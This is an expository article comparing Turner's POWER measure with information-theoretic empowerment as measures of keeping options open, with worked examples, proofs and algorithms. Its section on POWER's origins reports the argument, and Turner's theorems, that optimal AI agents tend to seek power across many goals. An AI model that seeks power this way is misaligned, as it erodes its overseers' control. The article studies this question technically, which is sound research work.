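# POWER and empowerment compared as measures of option value

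## What would a number for "options kept open" measure?

Option value is what someone gains by being able to decide later. For example, a traveller might pay extra for an open return ticket so they can choose the date once they know more. Economists have studied option value for decades. Researchers in artificial life and machine learning have since tried to calculate a similar value for every situation an agent might be in, without first specifying what the agent wants.

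In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, proposed POWER, which is roughly the best result an agent could obtain from a state, averaged over many possible goals. (The capitals distinguish the formal quantity from the everyday word.) A prisoner should score low on both measures, and a healthy person with money and a passport should score high. The mathematics is quite different, because POWER comes from the theory of optimal decisions and empowerment from the theory of communication.

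### States, actions and optimal value

Turner works with Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each state next. These depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Turner's informal companion post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, illustrates this with Pac-Man, where the state is the whole game screen and how the player got there doesn't matter.

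A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent collects that number whenever it is there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later: a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value. The value of a policy π from a state s is then the expected discounted total,

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

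and the optimal value is the largest such total that any policy achieves.

The companion post contains a small game. From a start state the agent can go to *candy* or to *wait*, and from *wait* it can go to *chocolate* or to *hug*. The agent never leaves candy, chocolate or hug once it gets there. Suppose candy is worth 0.6 per step, chocolate 0.9, hug 0.2, and the other two states nothing. Going straight to candy yields 0.6γ/(1−γ). Waiting and then taking chocolate yields 0.9γ²/(1−γ), because the reward is larger but starts one step later. At γ = 0.5 the totals are 0.6 and 0.45, so the best policy is to take the candy. At γ = 0.9 they are 5.4 and 7.29, so the best policy is to wait. The two totals are equal at γ = 2/3. If the transition probabilities are changed so that the move towards chocolate succeeds only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise ends at hug, the total for waiting at γ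 = 0.9 falls to about 6.16, which is still more than candy yields.

All of this assumes a particular reward function. If the hug were worth nothing and the chocolate 0.1, waiting would be a mistake at any discount rate. But in one obvious sense, the *wait* state leaves more options open than the *candy* state, whatever the rewards are.

### Choosing after the goal is known

Suppose an agent is at *wait*, and the values of chocolate and hug are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that must choose before the draws expects 1/2 from either option. An agent that sees the draws first takes the larger value. The larger value is below t only when both values are, which happens with probability t², so its density is 2t and its average is ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3. Seeing the draws before choosing is therefore worth 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

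That difference is the option value: the expected best minus the best expected. In symbols, with a ranging over the available actions and the expectation over possible goals,

option value = E[maxₐ value of a] − maxₐ E[value of a].

With n sure outcomes and the same kind of draws, the expected best is n/(n+1). The option value is 1/4 for three outcomes and about 0.41 for ten, and it always stays below 1/2. Going from n to n + 1 outcomes adds 1/((n+1)(n+2)), so the gain from each extra outcome shrinks quickly.

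Option value depends on more than the number of outcomes. If chocolate and hug were always worth the same, waiting for the draw would gain nothing, and the option value would be zero. If they were perfectly opposed, one worth x and the other 1 − x, the expected value of the better one would rise to 3/4 and the option value to 1/4. Any figure for option value therefore assumes something about which goals are likely and how the value of one outcome varies with the value of another.

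POWER uses the expected value of the best outcome without subtracting the highest expected value of any single outcome, which can change how states rank. For example, one state leads only to an outcome worth 0.9 under every goal, while another offers a choice between two outcomes whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The first state has the higher expected best, 0.9 against 2/3, but the second has the higher option value, 1/6 against 0. Turner's 2019 definition avoids this conflict because it draws every state's reward from the same distribution. An agent that commits in advance then expects the same average reward at each step, whatever it does and wherever it starts, so the subtraction would lower every state's score by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Later versions of the theorems, according to the companion post, no longer need rewards of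 that kind, so under them the two measures can rank states differently.

### What economists already knew about menus

The expected best has a longer history in economics. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one later. He assumed that a set is never worse than any of its subsets, and allowed a combined set to be strictly better than each of its parts. Under some further mild conditions, such a person behaves as if uncertain about their own future tastes.

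Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the idea with a diner who must choose today the menu for a dinner months away. A diner who already knows their future taste has no use for a second dish, because the menu is only as good as its best item. Someone who strictly prefers {fish, rice} both to {fish} and to {rice} must therefore have some doubt about what they will want. Kreps's theorem gives the value of a menu x as

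V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), the maximum running over the items b in x,

where each s is a possible future taste. If the tastes are equally likely, this is the expected best, up to a constant factor. Nehring (1999) calls the same quantity expected indirect utility.

The economists and Turner run the formula in opposite directions. Turner assumes a distribution over goals and computes a score; Kreps observes how someone ranks menus and infers the tastes. The inference turns out to be loose, and the reason bears directly on any attempt to measure options. Dekel and colleagues consider a diner who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Two quite different sets of tastes, A and B, both account for this (the dish names are added here for ease of reading):

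| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soup | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes score 4, 5 and 6 under A, and 3, 5 and 6 under B. Both rank the menus in the same order, so we couldn't tell A from B by observing choices among them.

When outcomes are certain, a simple count of options can agree with many different views about goals, but adding lotteries can reveal the differences. If a menu offers fish for certain and a coin toss between rice and soup, adding a coin toss between fish and rice leaves the score under A at 5, because the new item is never strictly the best. Under B, the score rises from 4.5 to 5, because the new item is the best under taste B2. Dekel and colleagues prove that once menus contain lotteries, and each future taste ranks lotteries by their expected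 utility, the set of tastes is essentially unique. Dekel, Lipman, Rustichini and Sarver later published a corrigendum with stronger axioms for two of the original paper's three representations, including the additive one that corresponds to the formula above.

The 2001 paper also drops Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse. A larger menu may bring temptation, weaken a strategic commitment or be harder to think through. Neither POWER nor empowerment allows for this, because both take a maximum over what the agent could do, and adding an option never lowers a maximum.

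### Information, in bits

Empowerment does not require a list of goals. It is based on the theory of sending messages through noisy channels that Shannon (1948) developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random quantity X, it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has zero.

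Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty a signal removes. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a bad telephone line, and the listener hears the wrong face one time in ten. Before the call the listener lacks one bit. Afterwards the listener is 90 per cent sure of the result and still lacks 0.47 bits, so the call has delivered about 0.53. In general

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

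where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A line that garbles half of all reports delivers nothing. A line that reverses every report delivers the full bit, because the listener can simply turn each report around. Mutual information registers whether the received signals differ reliably with what the friend sent, and it makes no difference whether the message is true, pleasant or useful.

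The amount also depends on how often the sender uses each signal. With the coin that lands heads nine times in ten instead of the fair one, the same bad line delivers about 0.21 bits of information, down from 0.53. To describe the line itself, we have to take the most information it can deliver over all frequencies of use, which engineers call the capacity of the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel in which the agent's actions are the message and its later observation is what arrives.

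### One action and its menu

The two measures are easiest to compare in a one-step setting. The agent acts once, and each action leads, with certainty or by chance, to an outcome state that the agent never leaves. The agent then observes this state. The agent's menu is the set of outcome distributions that its actions can produce. At *wait* in the candy game, the menu is {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, where each pair lists the probability of chocolate, then hug. If each move led to the other outcome one time in ten, the menu would be {(0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9)}.

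This menu is the same kind of object as the sets of lotteries in Dekel and colleagues, and it contains all the information about the agent's abilities required to compute either measure. Actions with identical consequences count once. Turner merges them into a single arrow, and Klyubin and colleagues note that action sequences with the same resulting distribution form one "meta-action". One computes the expected best by choosing a distribution over reward functions, finding what each item on the menu is worth under each reward function, and averaging the maxima. One computes the information by treating the menu as a communication line. The slippery menu above is the same as the bad line from the coin example, and an agent that uses its two actions equally often sends 0.53 bits through it.

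Limiting the agent to a single action also simplifies the comparison. The agent stays in whatever outcome it reaches, so the discount rate multiplies the value of every outcome by the same factor and cannot change which is best. It also doesn't matter whether the agent may revise its plan, because it has no later chance to do so. Any remaining disagreement between the two measures must come from how they score a menu.

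### Two different purposes

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function for each problem. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a more general drive, one that would serve agents with no task, and looked for it in the behaviour of animals, people and game players. One of their models was mobility in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player, which good players try to keep high. Their 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, describes empowerment as a generalised mobility that could guide an organism wherever evolution has not yet supplied a more specific drive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They want the research programme both to let artificial agents decide what to do without a built-in task and to find a proxy for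 future reproductive success that an organism could follow during its lifetime.

POWER came out of an argument about how advanced AI systems would behave. In 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that such systems might seek power under a wide range of goals, because power helps with nearly all of them. Turner gives the example of someone who must reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible, and who will probably begin by driving to the nearest airport. Sceptics such as Steven Pinker replied that this reads human urges into machines. Turner set out to formalise the dispute, so he needed a mathematical definition of power as the ability to achieve goals in general. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) then proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend towards power. How much this matters for real systems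 is a separate question. In a 2023 note on the companion post, Turner stood by the narrow technical claims but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

Empowerment began as something for an agent to pursue, while POWER began as something for an analyst to calculate about an agent pursuing something else. Their sizes can't be compared directly, because POWER is measured in units of reward and empowerment in bits, but their orderings can. An agent that wants to keep its options open when choosing between two branches only needs to know which one scores higher, and it is far from obvious that POWER and empowerment always favor the same branch.

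## How does POWER score a state?

POWER starts from a list of everything an agent could do from a state. Suppose the agent follows one fixed policy. Its visit distribution f records how much discounted time it spends in each state, where a visit t steps from now counts γᵗ:

f(s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s′ at time t).

In the candy game, an agent that starts at *wait*, moves to chocolate and stays there has a visit distribution of 1 for *wait*, γ/(1−γ) for chocolate and 0 for every other state. At γ = 0.9, the chocolate entry is 9. The entries of any visit distribution add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here, so policies differ only in how they divide that total among the states.

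The value of a policy is its visit distribution multiplied by the rewards, state by state, and summed. Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions that an agent can produce from s. It is enough to include policies that always take the same action in the same state, so the set is finite. The optimal value of s under a reward function R is then

V*(s) = max Σ f(s′)R(s′), with the maximum running over the f in F(s).

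In this formula, F(s) depends only on how the environment works and R depends only on what the agent wants, so we can hold F(s) fixed and vary R.

Turner and colleagues call a member of F(s) dominated if no reward function makes it strictly better than all the others. For example, if an agent can settle in either of two rooms, pacing between them is dominated, because pacing earns a weighted average of the two rewards and settling in the better room earns at least as much. Dropping the dominated members leaves every optimal value unchanged.

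The next step is to average V*(s) over a distribution of reward functions. Any distribution works if its rewards stay within fixed bounds, which ensures that the average exists. This average optimal value is nearly POWER, but it has two faults.

### Two corrections

The first fault is that V*(s) includes the reward for being in s now. Suppose two states offer exactly the same moves, but the first always gives a reward of 1 and the second always gives 0. The average optimal value of the first is higher by 1, even though it gives the agent no more options. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is.

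The second fault is one of scale. The weights on the remaining rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ). That is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. The result is the definition:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where the expectation runs over the reward functions. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards that an optimal agent collects from the next step onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. Doubling every reward doubles the POWER of every state, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every POWER, so neither change affects how states rank.

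Turner and colleagues prove that POWER varies continuously with γ, so they define it at γ = 0 and γ = 1 by taking limits. At γ = 0, only the reward at the next step counts. At γ = 1, only the long-run average reward counts, so POWER depends on where the agent can end up, not how long it takes to get there.

The subtraction removes the current state's reward only once. If the agent stays where it is, it collects that reward again at every later step, and POWER includes these later rewards. A state with no way out therefore has a POWER equal to its average reward rather than zero.

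### POWER when the agent acts once

Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER equals

E[max over policies of (1−γ) × the expected value of the next state].

In the one-step setting, the next state s′ is one that the agent never leaves, so its value is R(s′)/(1−γ). The two factors of 1−γ cancel, which leaves

POWER(s) = E[maxₐ Σ pₐ(s′)R(s′)],

where pₐ(s′) is the probability that action a leads to s′. This is the expected best of the menu, and the discount rate has dropped out completely.

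In the candy game, if the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER at *wait* is the expected value of the larger reward, which is 2/3. If each move leads to the other outcome one time in ten, the two actions have mean rewards 0.9x + 0.1y and 0.1x + 0.9y, where x and y are the rewards of chocolate and hug. The larger mean is (x + y)/2 + 0.4|x − y|. The average distance between two uniform draws is 1/3, so POWER falls to 1/2 + 0.4/3, or about 0.63.

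### Three states worked through

Discounting starts to matter once the agent can move again. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with three states from a small environment, which we can think of as places to live.

The first is a dead end, where the agent stays for good. The second is a house with a cottage nearby. The agent can stay at the house or go to the cottage, but it has to return to the house after one night. The third is a flat with another flat next door, and the agent can settle in either. All rewards are independent and uniformly distributed.

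From the dead end, the agent collects the same reward at every step, so POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. From the first flat, the agent moves to the better flat at once, or stays if it is already there. It then collects the larger of two draws at every step from the next one onwards, so POWER is the average of that larger draw, 2/3.

The house takes more work. Let x be the reward at the house and y the reward at the cottage. If x is larger, the agent stays put and gets x at every step. If y is larger, it alternates, collecting y at steps 1, 3, 5 and x at steps 2, 4, 6. The discounted total is γ(y + γx)/(1−γ²), and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives (y + γx)/(1 + γ). We can write both cases as one expression, (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ), whose average is

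POWER(house) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| House | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| First flat | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent that cares only about tomorrow is as well placed at the house as at the flat, because from either one it can choose the better of two places to go. A patient agent does worse at the house, because it can stay at the cottage only every other night. Both states give access to two places, so counting reachable places would not show this difference.

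### A ceiling, and why small moves matter little

POWER never exceeds the expected maximum reward over all states, because no agent can do better than collect the highest reward at every step. A state reaches this ceiling if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there. With N states and independent, uniformly distributed rewards, the ceiling is N/(N+1), or 0.9 for nine states.

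If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). This is because an agent in the weaker state can always move to the stronger one and continue from there. It loses one step, which has a weight of only 1 − γ and during which it earns at least b. The house and the cottage are such a pair. At γ = 0.9, the house has a POWER of about 0.588 and the cottage about 0.579, a gap of 0.009, which is below the bound of 0.1.

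With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no reversible move of this kind can change POWER by more than 0.01. So for a patient agent, large differences in POWER come from moves that are difficult or impossible to undo, such as entering the dead end.

### When does a state have more POWER for "most" goals?

All the numbers so far are for independent, uniformly distributed rewards, and POWER can change a great deal under another distribution. If the reward is certain to be 1 at the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the dead end has a POWER of 1 and the first flat has a POWER of 0. Does the flat have more POWER in any sense that doesn't depend on one particular distribution?

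Turner and colleagues answer by reshuffling the rewards. In a world with only the dead end and the two flats, the rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 can be assigned in six ways. The dead end's score is its own reward, and the first flat's score is the higher of the two flats' rewards. The dead end scores higher only when it receives the 0.9, which happens in two of the six cases, and the first flat scores higher in the other four.

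The same reshuffling works on a distribution of reward functions, by swapping which state's reward follows which pattern. The set of all the resulting distributions is the orbit of the original. Turner and colleagues say that one state has at least as much POWER as another for most distributions if, in every orbit, the first state has strictly more POWER at least as often as the second does. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give an orbit with three members. The flat has more POWER when the dead end receives the 0.1, and the other two members are ties, which count for neither state, so the flat is ahead once and the dead end is never ahead.

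Counting cases is impractical for larger environments, so Turner and colleagues prove a shortcut, Proposition 6.6. If the options at one state contain a relabelled copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions, at every discount rate. The relabelling must swap states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged, and the copy can omit the second state's dominated options.

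To compare the house with the first flat, we swap the two, and we also swap the cottage with the second flat. An agent at the house can either stay there or alternate between the house and the cottage. After the swap, these options become staying in the first flat and alternating between the flats. An agent in the first flat can do both, and it can also settle in the second flat, so the condition holds.

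The proof pairs each reward distribution that favours the house with one that favours the flat. Suppose the house has more POWER than the flat under some distribution D. The proof swaps the rewards in the same way as the states. An agent in the flat can then follow a copy of every route from the house, with the same rewards that route had before the swap, so the flat's POWER is now at least what the house's was. An agent at the house can follow copies of only some of the routes from the flat, so the house's POWER is now at most what the flat's was. The flat therefore now has more POWER than the house. Different distributions remain different after the swap, so each distribution that favours the house has its own partner.

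If the first state also has an undominated option outside the copy, such as settling in the second flat, the result is strict, meaning that the reverse "most" claim is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution, reshuffling changes nothing and the orbit has only one member. "Most" then means "always", so the first state has at least as much POWER as the second state.

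The proposition has some important limits:

- It counts every reshuffling equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some may be far more likely than others in practice, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that nobody can always rank options by power without information about an agent's final goals.
- It compares states two at a time. The house beats the dead end for most distributions and the flat beats the house for most distributions, but these may be different distributions, so it doesn't follow that most of them put all three in that order.
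- The copy has to be exact. Suppose the move to the second flat fails one time in twenty and leaves the agent where it was. The flat then no longer offers a copy of the alternating route, and the proposition doesn't apply. But under uniform independent rewards at γ = 0.9, the flat would still score 0.666 against 0.588 for the house.

### More POWER does not mean more often optimal

Turner and colleagues say that an action seeks more POWER than another when the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. In some environments, optimal agents don't usually take such actions.

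An action that leads to a state with higher POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one counterexample, an agent can go north or north-east from its starting state. With uniform independent rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

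These numbers come from a map of four places connected by one-way roads. From the start, one road leads north to a village and another leads north-east to a town. A third road runs from the village to the town, and a fourth runs from the town to a port. A traveller can settle in the village, the town or the port.

A traveller in the village can choose any of the three places. At γ = 1 the length of the journey doesn't affect POWER, so the village's score is the expected best of three draws, 3/4. Only two places can be reached from the town, so its score is 2/3. But a traveller at the start who knows their goal has no reason to keep all three places open. Each place is the best with probability 1/3. The traveller should go north if the village is best, and straight to the town if the town or the port is best, because the detour through the village would delay their arrival. As γ approaches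 1, the loss from this delay becomes tiny relative to the total but never reaches zero. Turner and colleagues define optimality at γ = 1 as the limit of optimality at lower discount rates, so the direct route is still optimal there.

The two numbers differ because the probability of being optimal depends only on how many goals favour an action, while POWER also depends on how much is at stake. For two-thirds of goals, being in the village is no better than being in the town. For the remaining third, it is better by the gap between the best and second-best of three draws, which averages 1/4. One-third of 1/4 is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Turner and colleagues compare this distinction to the one between a mean and a median.

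A traveller in the village can end up anywhere that a traveller in the town can, so at γ = 1 the village has at least as much POWER as the town for most reward distributions. The example therefore doesn't depend on rewards being uniform. Going north tends to seek POWER, but it doesn't tend to be optimal.

When the branches of a fork never lead to the same final destinations, and the destinations on one branch contain a relabelled copy of those on the other, the larger branch tends to have more POWER, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends to choose it. On the map above, the branches rejoin at the town, so this result doesn't apply. Anyone who uses POWER to predict behaviour has to check for detours like this one. The check isn't needed when we only want to score how much an agent could achieve from a state, because POWER measures that whether or not an optimal agent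 would go there.

### Calculating POWER in practice

Turner and colleagues link to code that computes POWER exactly for small deterministic environments with uniform independent rewards. But listing every policy soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. Two actions in each of 20 states already give more than a million policies, although many of them may produce the same visit distribution.

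The alternative is to estimate POWER by sampling. We draw a reward function at random, calculate the optimal value of every state under it, subtract each state's own reward, and multiply by (1−γ)/γ. We then repeat this with new draws and average the results for each state. For example, suppose that at γ = 0.9 the first draw gives the house a reward of 0.3 and the cottage 0.8. The best plan is to alternate between them, which scores (0.8 + 0.27)/1.9, or about 0.563. If the second draw gives them 0.6 and 0.2, the best plan is to stay at the house, which scores 0.6. The average is 0.582, which is close to the true 0.588, but only by luck.

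If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of draws, so ten thousand draws reduce it to 0.005 or less. Each draw gives a score for every state, so two states can be compared on the same draws. This usually ranks them more reliably than using separate draws, because a draw with high rewards tends to raise both scores.

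Solving for the optimal values is the expensive part. The usual method, value iteration, starts from a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces it with

R(s) + γ · maxₐ E[value of the next state].

Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 66 passes at γ = 0.9 and about 690 at γ = 0.99, so scoring takes more computation for patient agents. Edouard Harris, who has studied power-seeking among several agents on small grids, points readers to POWERplay, an open-source toolkit for power-seeking experiments.

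Sampling goals estimates the average over them, but each sampled problem still needs an optimal solution. In a large environment, an approximate solver may find only a suboptimal policy, and the estimate of POWER will then tend to be too low. It will be underestimated more for states whose best options are hard to find than for states whose options are obvious, which can change the ranking. The definition of POWER assumes an optimal agent, although *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the results on power-seeking to agents that are not optimal.

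## How does empowerment score a state?

Empowerment needs no goals, so we don't sample reward functions or look for a best plan. To score a state, we choose a horizon n and list every sequence of n actions the agent could take from that state. For each sequence, we work out how likely each sensor reading is after the last action. This gives a menu like the one in the one-step setting, except that each item comes from a sequence of actions instead of a single action.

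Klyubin and colleagues treat this menu as a communication channel from the action sequence to the final sensor reading. Let p(o | a) be the probability of reading o after sequence a, and suppose the agent picks each sequence with probability p(a). The mutual information between sequence and reading can then be written as

I = Σ p(a) p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)],

where the sum runs over all sequences and readings, and p(o) = Σ p(a) p(o | a) is the overall chance of reading o. The state's n-step empowerment is the largest value of I over all choices of p(a), which is the capacity of the channel.

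In the candy game, suppose the agent has two buttons and a sensor that shows its current state. At the start, left leads to candy and right leads to *wait*. At *wait*, left leads to chocolate and right leads to hug. One step from the start, the agent is at either candy or *wait*, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. Of the four two-step sequences, left-left and left-right both end at candy, so there are three different endings. The agent sends the most information by making these endings equally likely, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At candy, empowerment is zero at every horizon because no button changes the sensor reading. POWER instead gives such a dead end its average reward.

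This definition assumes that the agent commits to the whole sequence in advance, and it counts only the last reading. Klyubin and colleagues chose this for simplicity, though they note that the effects of the actions could be "smeared" over several readings. Empowerment also depends on the choice of sensor. If the agent couldn't tell chocolate from hug, its empowerment at *wait* would be zero.

### What capacity promises

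Salge and colleagues describe channel capacity as the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can reliably transmit information. This rate describes many uses of the channel and can be misleading about a single use.

Suppose each move from *wait* leads to the wrong outcome 11 per cent of the time. The capacity is then almost exactly 0.5 bits, so a sender can get nearly 500 bits through in a thousand uses with few errors. The simplest method is to send each bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote. This cuts the error rate to about 3.4 per cent, but it also lowers the rate to a third of a bit per use. More repetition would reduce the errors further and slow the rate towards zero. Shannon proved that codes that spread each message over a long block of uses can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, but no code can do this at a rate above capacity.

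An agent that passes through *wait* once has only one attempt, so it can't use a code like this. Two states with the same capacity may also offer very different chances of success in one attempt. For example, suppose a vending machine has two buttons, and each delivers its own prize half of the time and otherwise a token that is the same for both. Only a prize reveals which button the agent pressed, so the capacity is half a bit. Empowerment is therefore the same at the machine as at the slippery *wait* state, but the agent gets the outcome it wants 89 per cent of the time at *wait* and only 50 per cent at the machine.

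### Why the mix of actions matters

An agent that always presses the same button sends no information, even if every button works. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) describes capacity as a thought experiment in which we can change the input distribution. Because empowerment is a capacity, it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does.

A simpler score would assume that the agent chooses evenly among its actions. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why this can go wrong. Their agent has 100 actions. The first 99 all lead to state 1, and the last leads to state 2. If the agent chooses evenly, it reaches state 2 once in a hundred tries. Each action has a certain outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome:

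0.01 × log₂ 100 + 0.99 × log₂ (100/99) ≈ 0.0664 + 0.0144 ≈ 0.081 bits.

This suggests that the agent has almost no influence, although it can choose freely between two states. To find the capacity, we give half of the probability to the last action and split the other half among the first 99 in any way. The two states are then equally likely, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Jung and colleagues report the two values as roughly 0.05 and 0.69 nats, though the first is more exactly 0.056. A nat is the unit based on the natural logarithm and equals about 1.44 bits.

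Longer horizons make the problem worse, because many sequences may lead to the same place. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions and starts next to a dead end. An even choice among sequences gives 1 bit at one step, about 0.8 bits at two steps and about 0.2 bits at five, because most of the 32 five-step sequences end in the dead end. The capacity stays at 1 bit throughout. Adding duplicate buttons would also leave the capacity unchanged, but it would change the score based on even choices.

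### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When every outcome is certain, the best mix simply makes all the different outcomes equally likely. With noise there is usually no simple formula, but Blahut and Arimoto each published a method in 1972 that finds the best mix by repeated adjustment:

1. Give every action a starting probability above zero.
2. Calculate the overall outcome distribution, p(o), that this mix produces.
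3. For each action, calculate d(a) = Σ p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)]. This is large when the action's outcomes differ a lot from the overall distribution.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then divide all the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the mutual information barely changes. At any point, the mutual information is the average of the d(a), weighted by the current probabilities.

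For example, suppose a safe action always leads to chocolate, and a risky action leads to hug half the time and to chocolate otherwise. We start with a probability of 0.5 for each action. Chocolate then has an overall probability of 0.75 and hug 0.25. For the safe action, d is log₂ (1/0.75), or 0.415. For the risky action, d is ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25), or 0.208. The mutual information is the average of the two, 0.311 bits.

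The safe action has the larger d, so its probability goes up. Multiplying each action's probability by its power of 2 gives 0.5 × 1.333 = 0.667 for the safe action and 0.5 × 1.155 = 0.577 for the risky one. Dividing by their sum, 1.244, gives new probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464. The table shows this update, the next one and the final result.

| | Safe action | Risky action | d (safe) | d (risky) | Information (bits) |
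|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After one update | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| After two updates | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Each action must start with a probability above zero because the algorithm updates probabilities only by multiplying them, so a zero would stay zero. Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019) show in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* that after N updates, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/N.

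The number of sequences is a bigger obstacle than the number of updates. With five actions, there are 125 possible sequences over three steps and almost ten million over ten. To look further ahead without adding sequences, Jung and colleagues hold each action constant for several steps of their simulation.

Jung and colleagues interpret the result as the logarithm of an effective number of outcomes. In the example above, 2 to the power 0.322 is 1.25, so the safe and risky actions together count as 1.25 clearly separate outcomes. They also score a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where each move has a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. On their maps, three-step empowerment runs from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or from about 5 to 16 effective outcomes. It is low in the corners and high in the centre. It also rises near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gives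 the taxi another way to change the world.

### The centre and radius of a menu

The quantity d(a) in the algorithm is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) log₂ [P(o) / Q(o)].

Suppose we design a code for recording outcomes that we expect to follow Q, but they actually follow P. The divergence is the average number of extra bits we need per outcome. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and it is infinite if P can produce an outcome that Q rules out. Swapping P and Q can change the divergence. A coin that always lands heads has a divergence of 1 bit from a fair coin, but a fair coin has an infinite divergence from a coin that always lands heads.

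Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the actions' outcome distributions from the overall distribution, the form used in *Entropy production in communication channels* (2023). In the last row of the table, both actions have a divergence equal to the capacity. In any menu, the same is true of every action that the best mix uses. If one had a larger divergence than the others, the agent could send more information by using it more often. Actions that the best mix leaves out have divergences no larger than the capacity.

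This gives a second way to define capacity, with no mention of messages:

capacity = min over Q of max over a of D(pₐ‖Q),

where pₐ is the outcome distribution of action a. We choose one reference distribution Q, then look for the item on the menu that diverges from it most, and we want this worst case to be as small as possible. Take the safe and risky actions again. If Q gives chocolate and hug 0.5 each, the safe action diverges by 1 bit. If Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the risky action diverges by about 0.74 bits. The best choice is 0.8 and 0.2, which is the overall distribution in the last row of the table, and both actions then diverge by 0.322 bits. In the vocabulary of *The Renyi Capacity and Center* (2016), the best reference is the centre of the menu and the worst-case divergence is its radius. Each menu has only one centre.

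We can also use the second definition to decide when to stop the algorithm. The mutual information for any mix of actions is a lower bound on the capacity, and the worst-case divergence from any reference distribution Q is an upper bound. The upper bound holds because, for any mix of actions, the largest divergence from Q is at least the average, which equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the overall distribution from Q. In the example, these bounds place the capacity between 0.311 and 0.415 bits at the start and between 0.320 and 0.359 bits after two updates.

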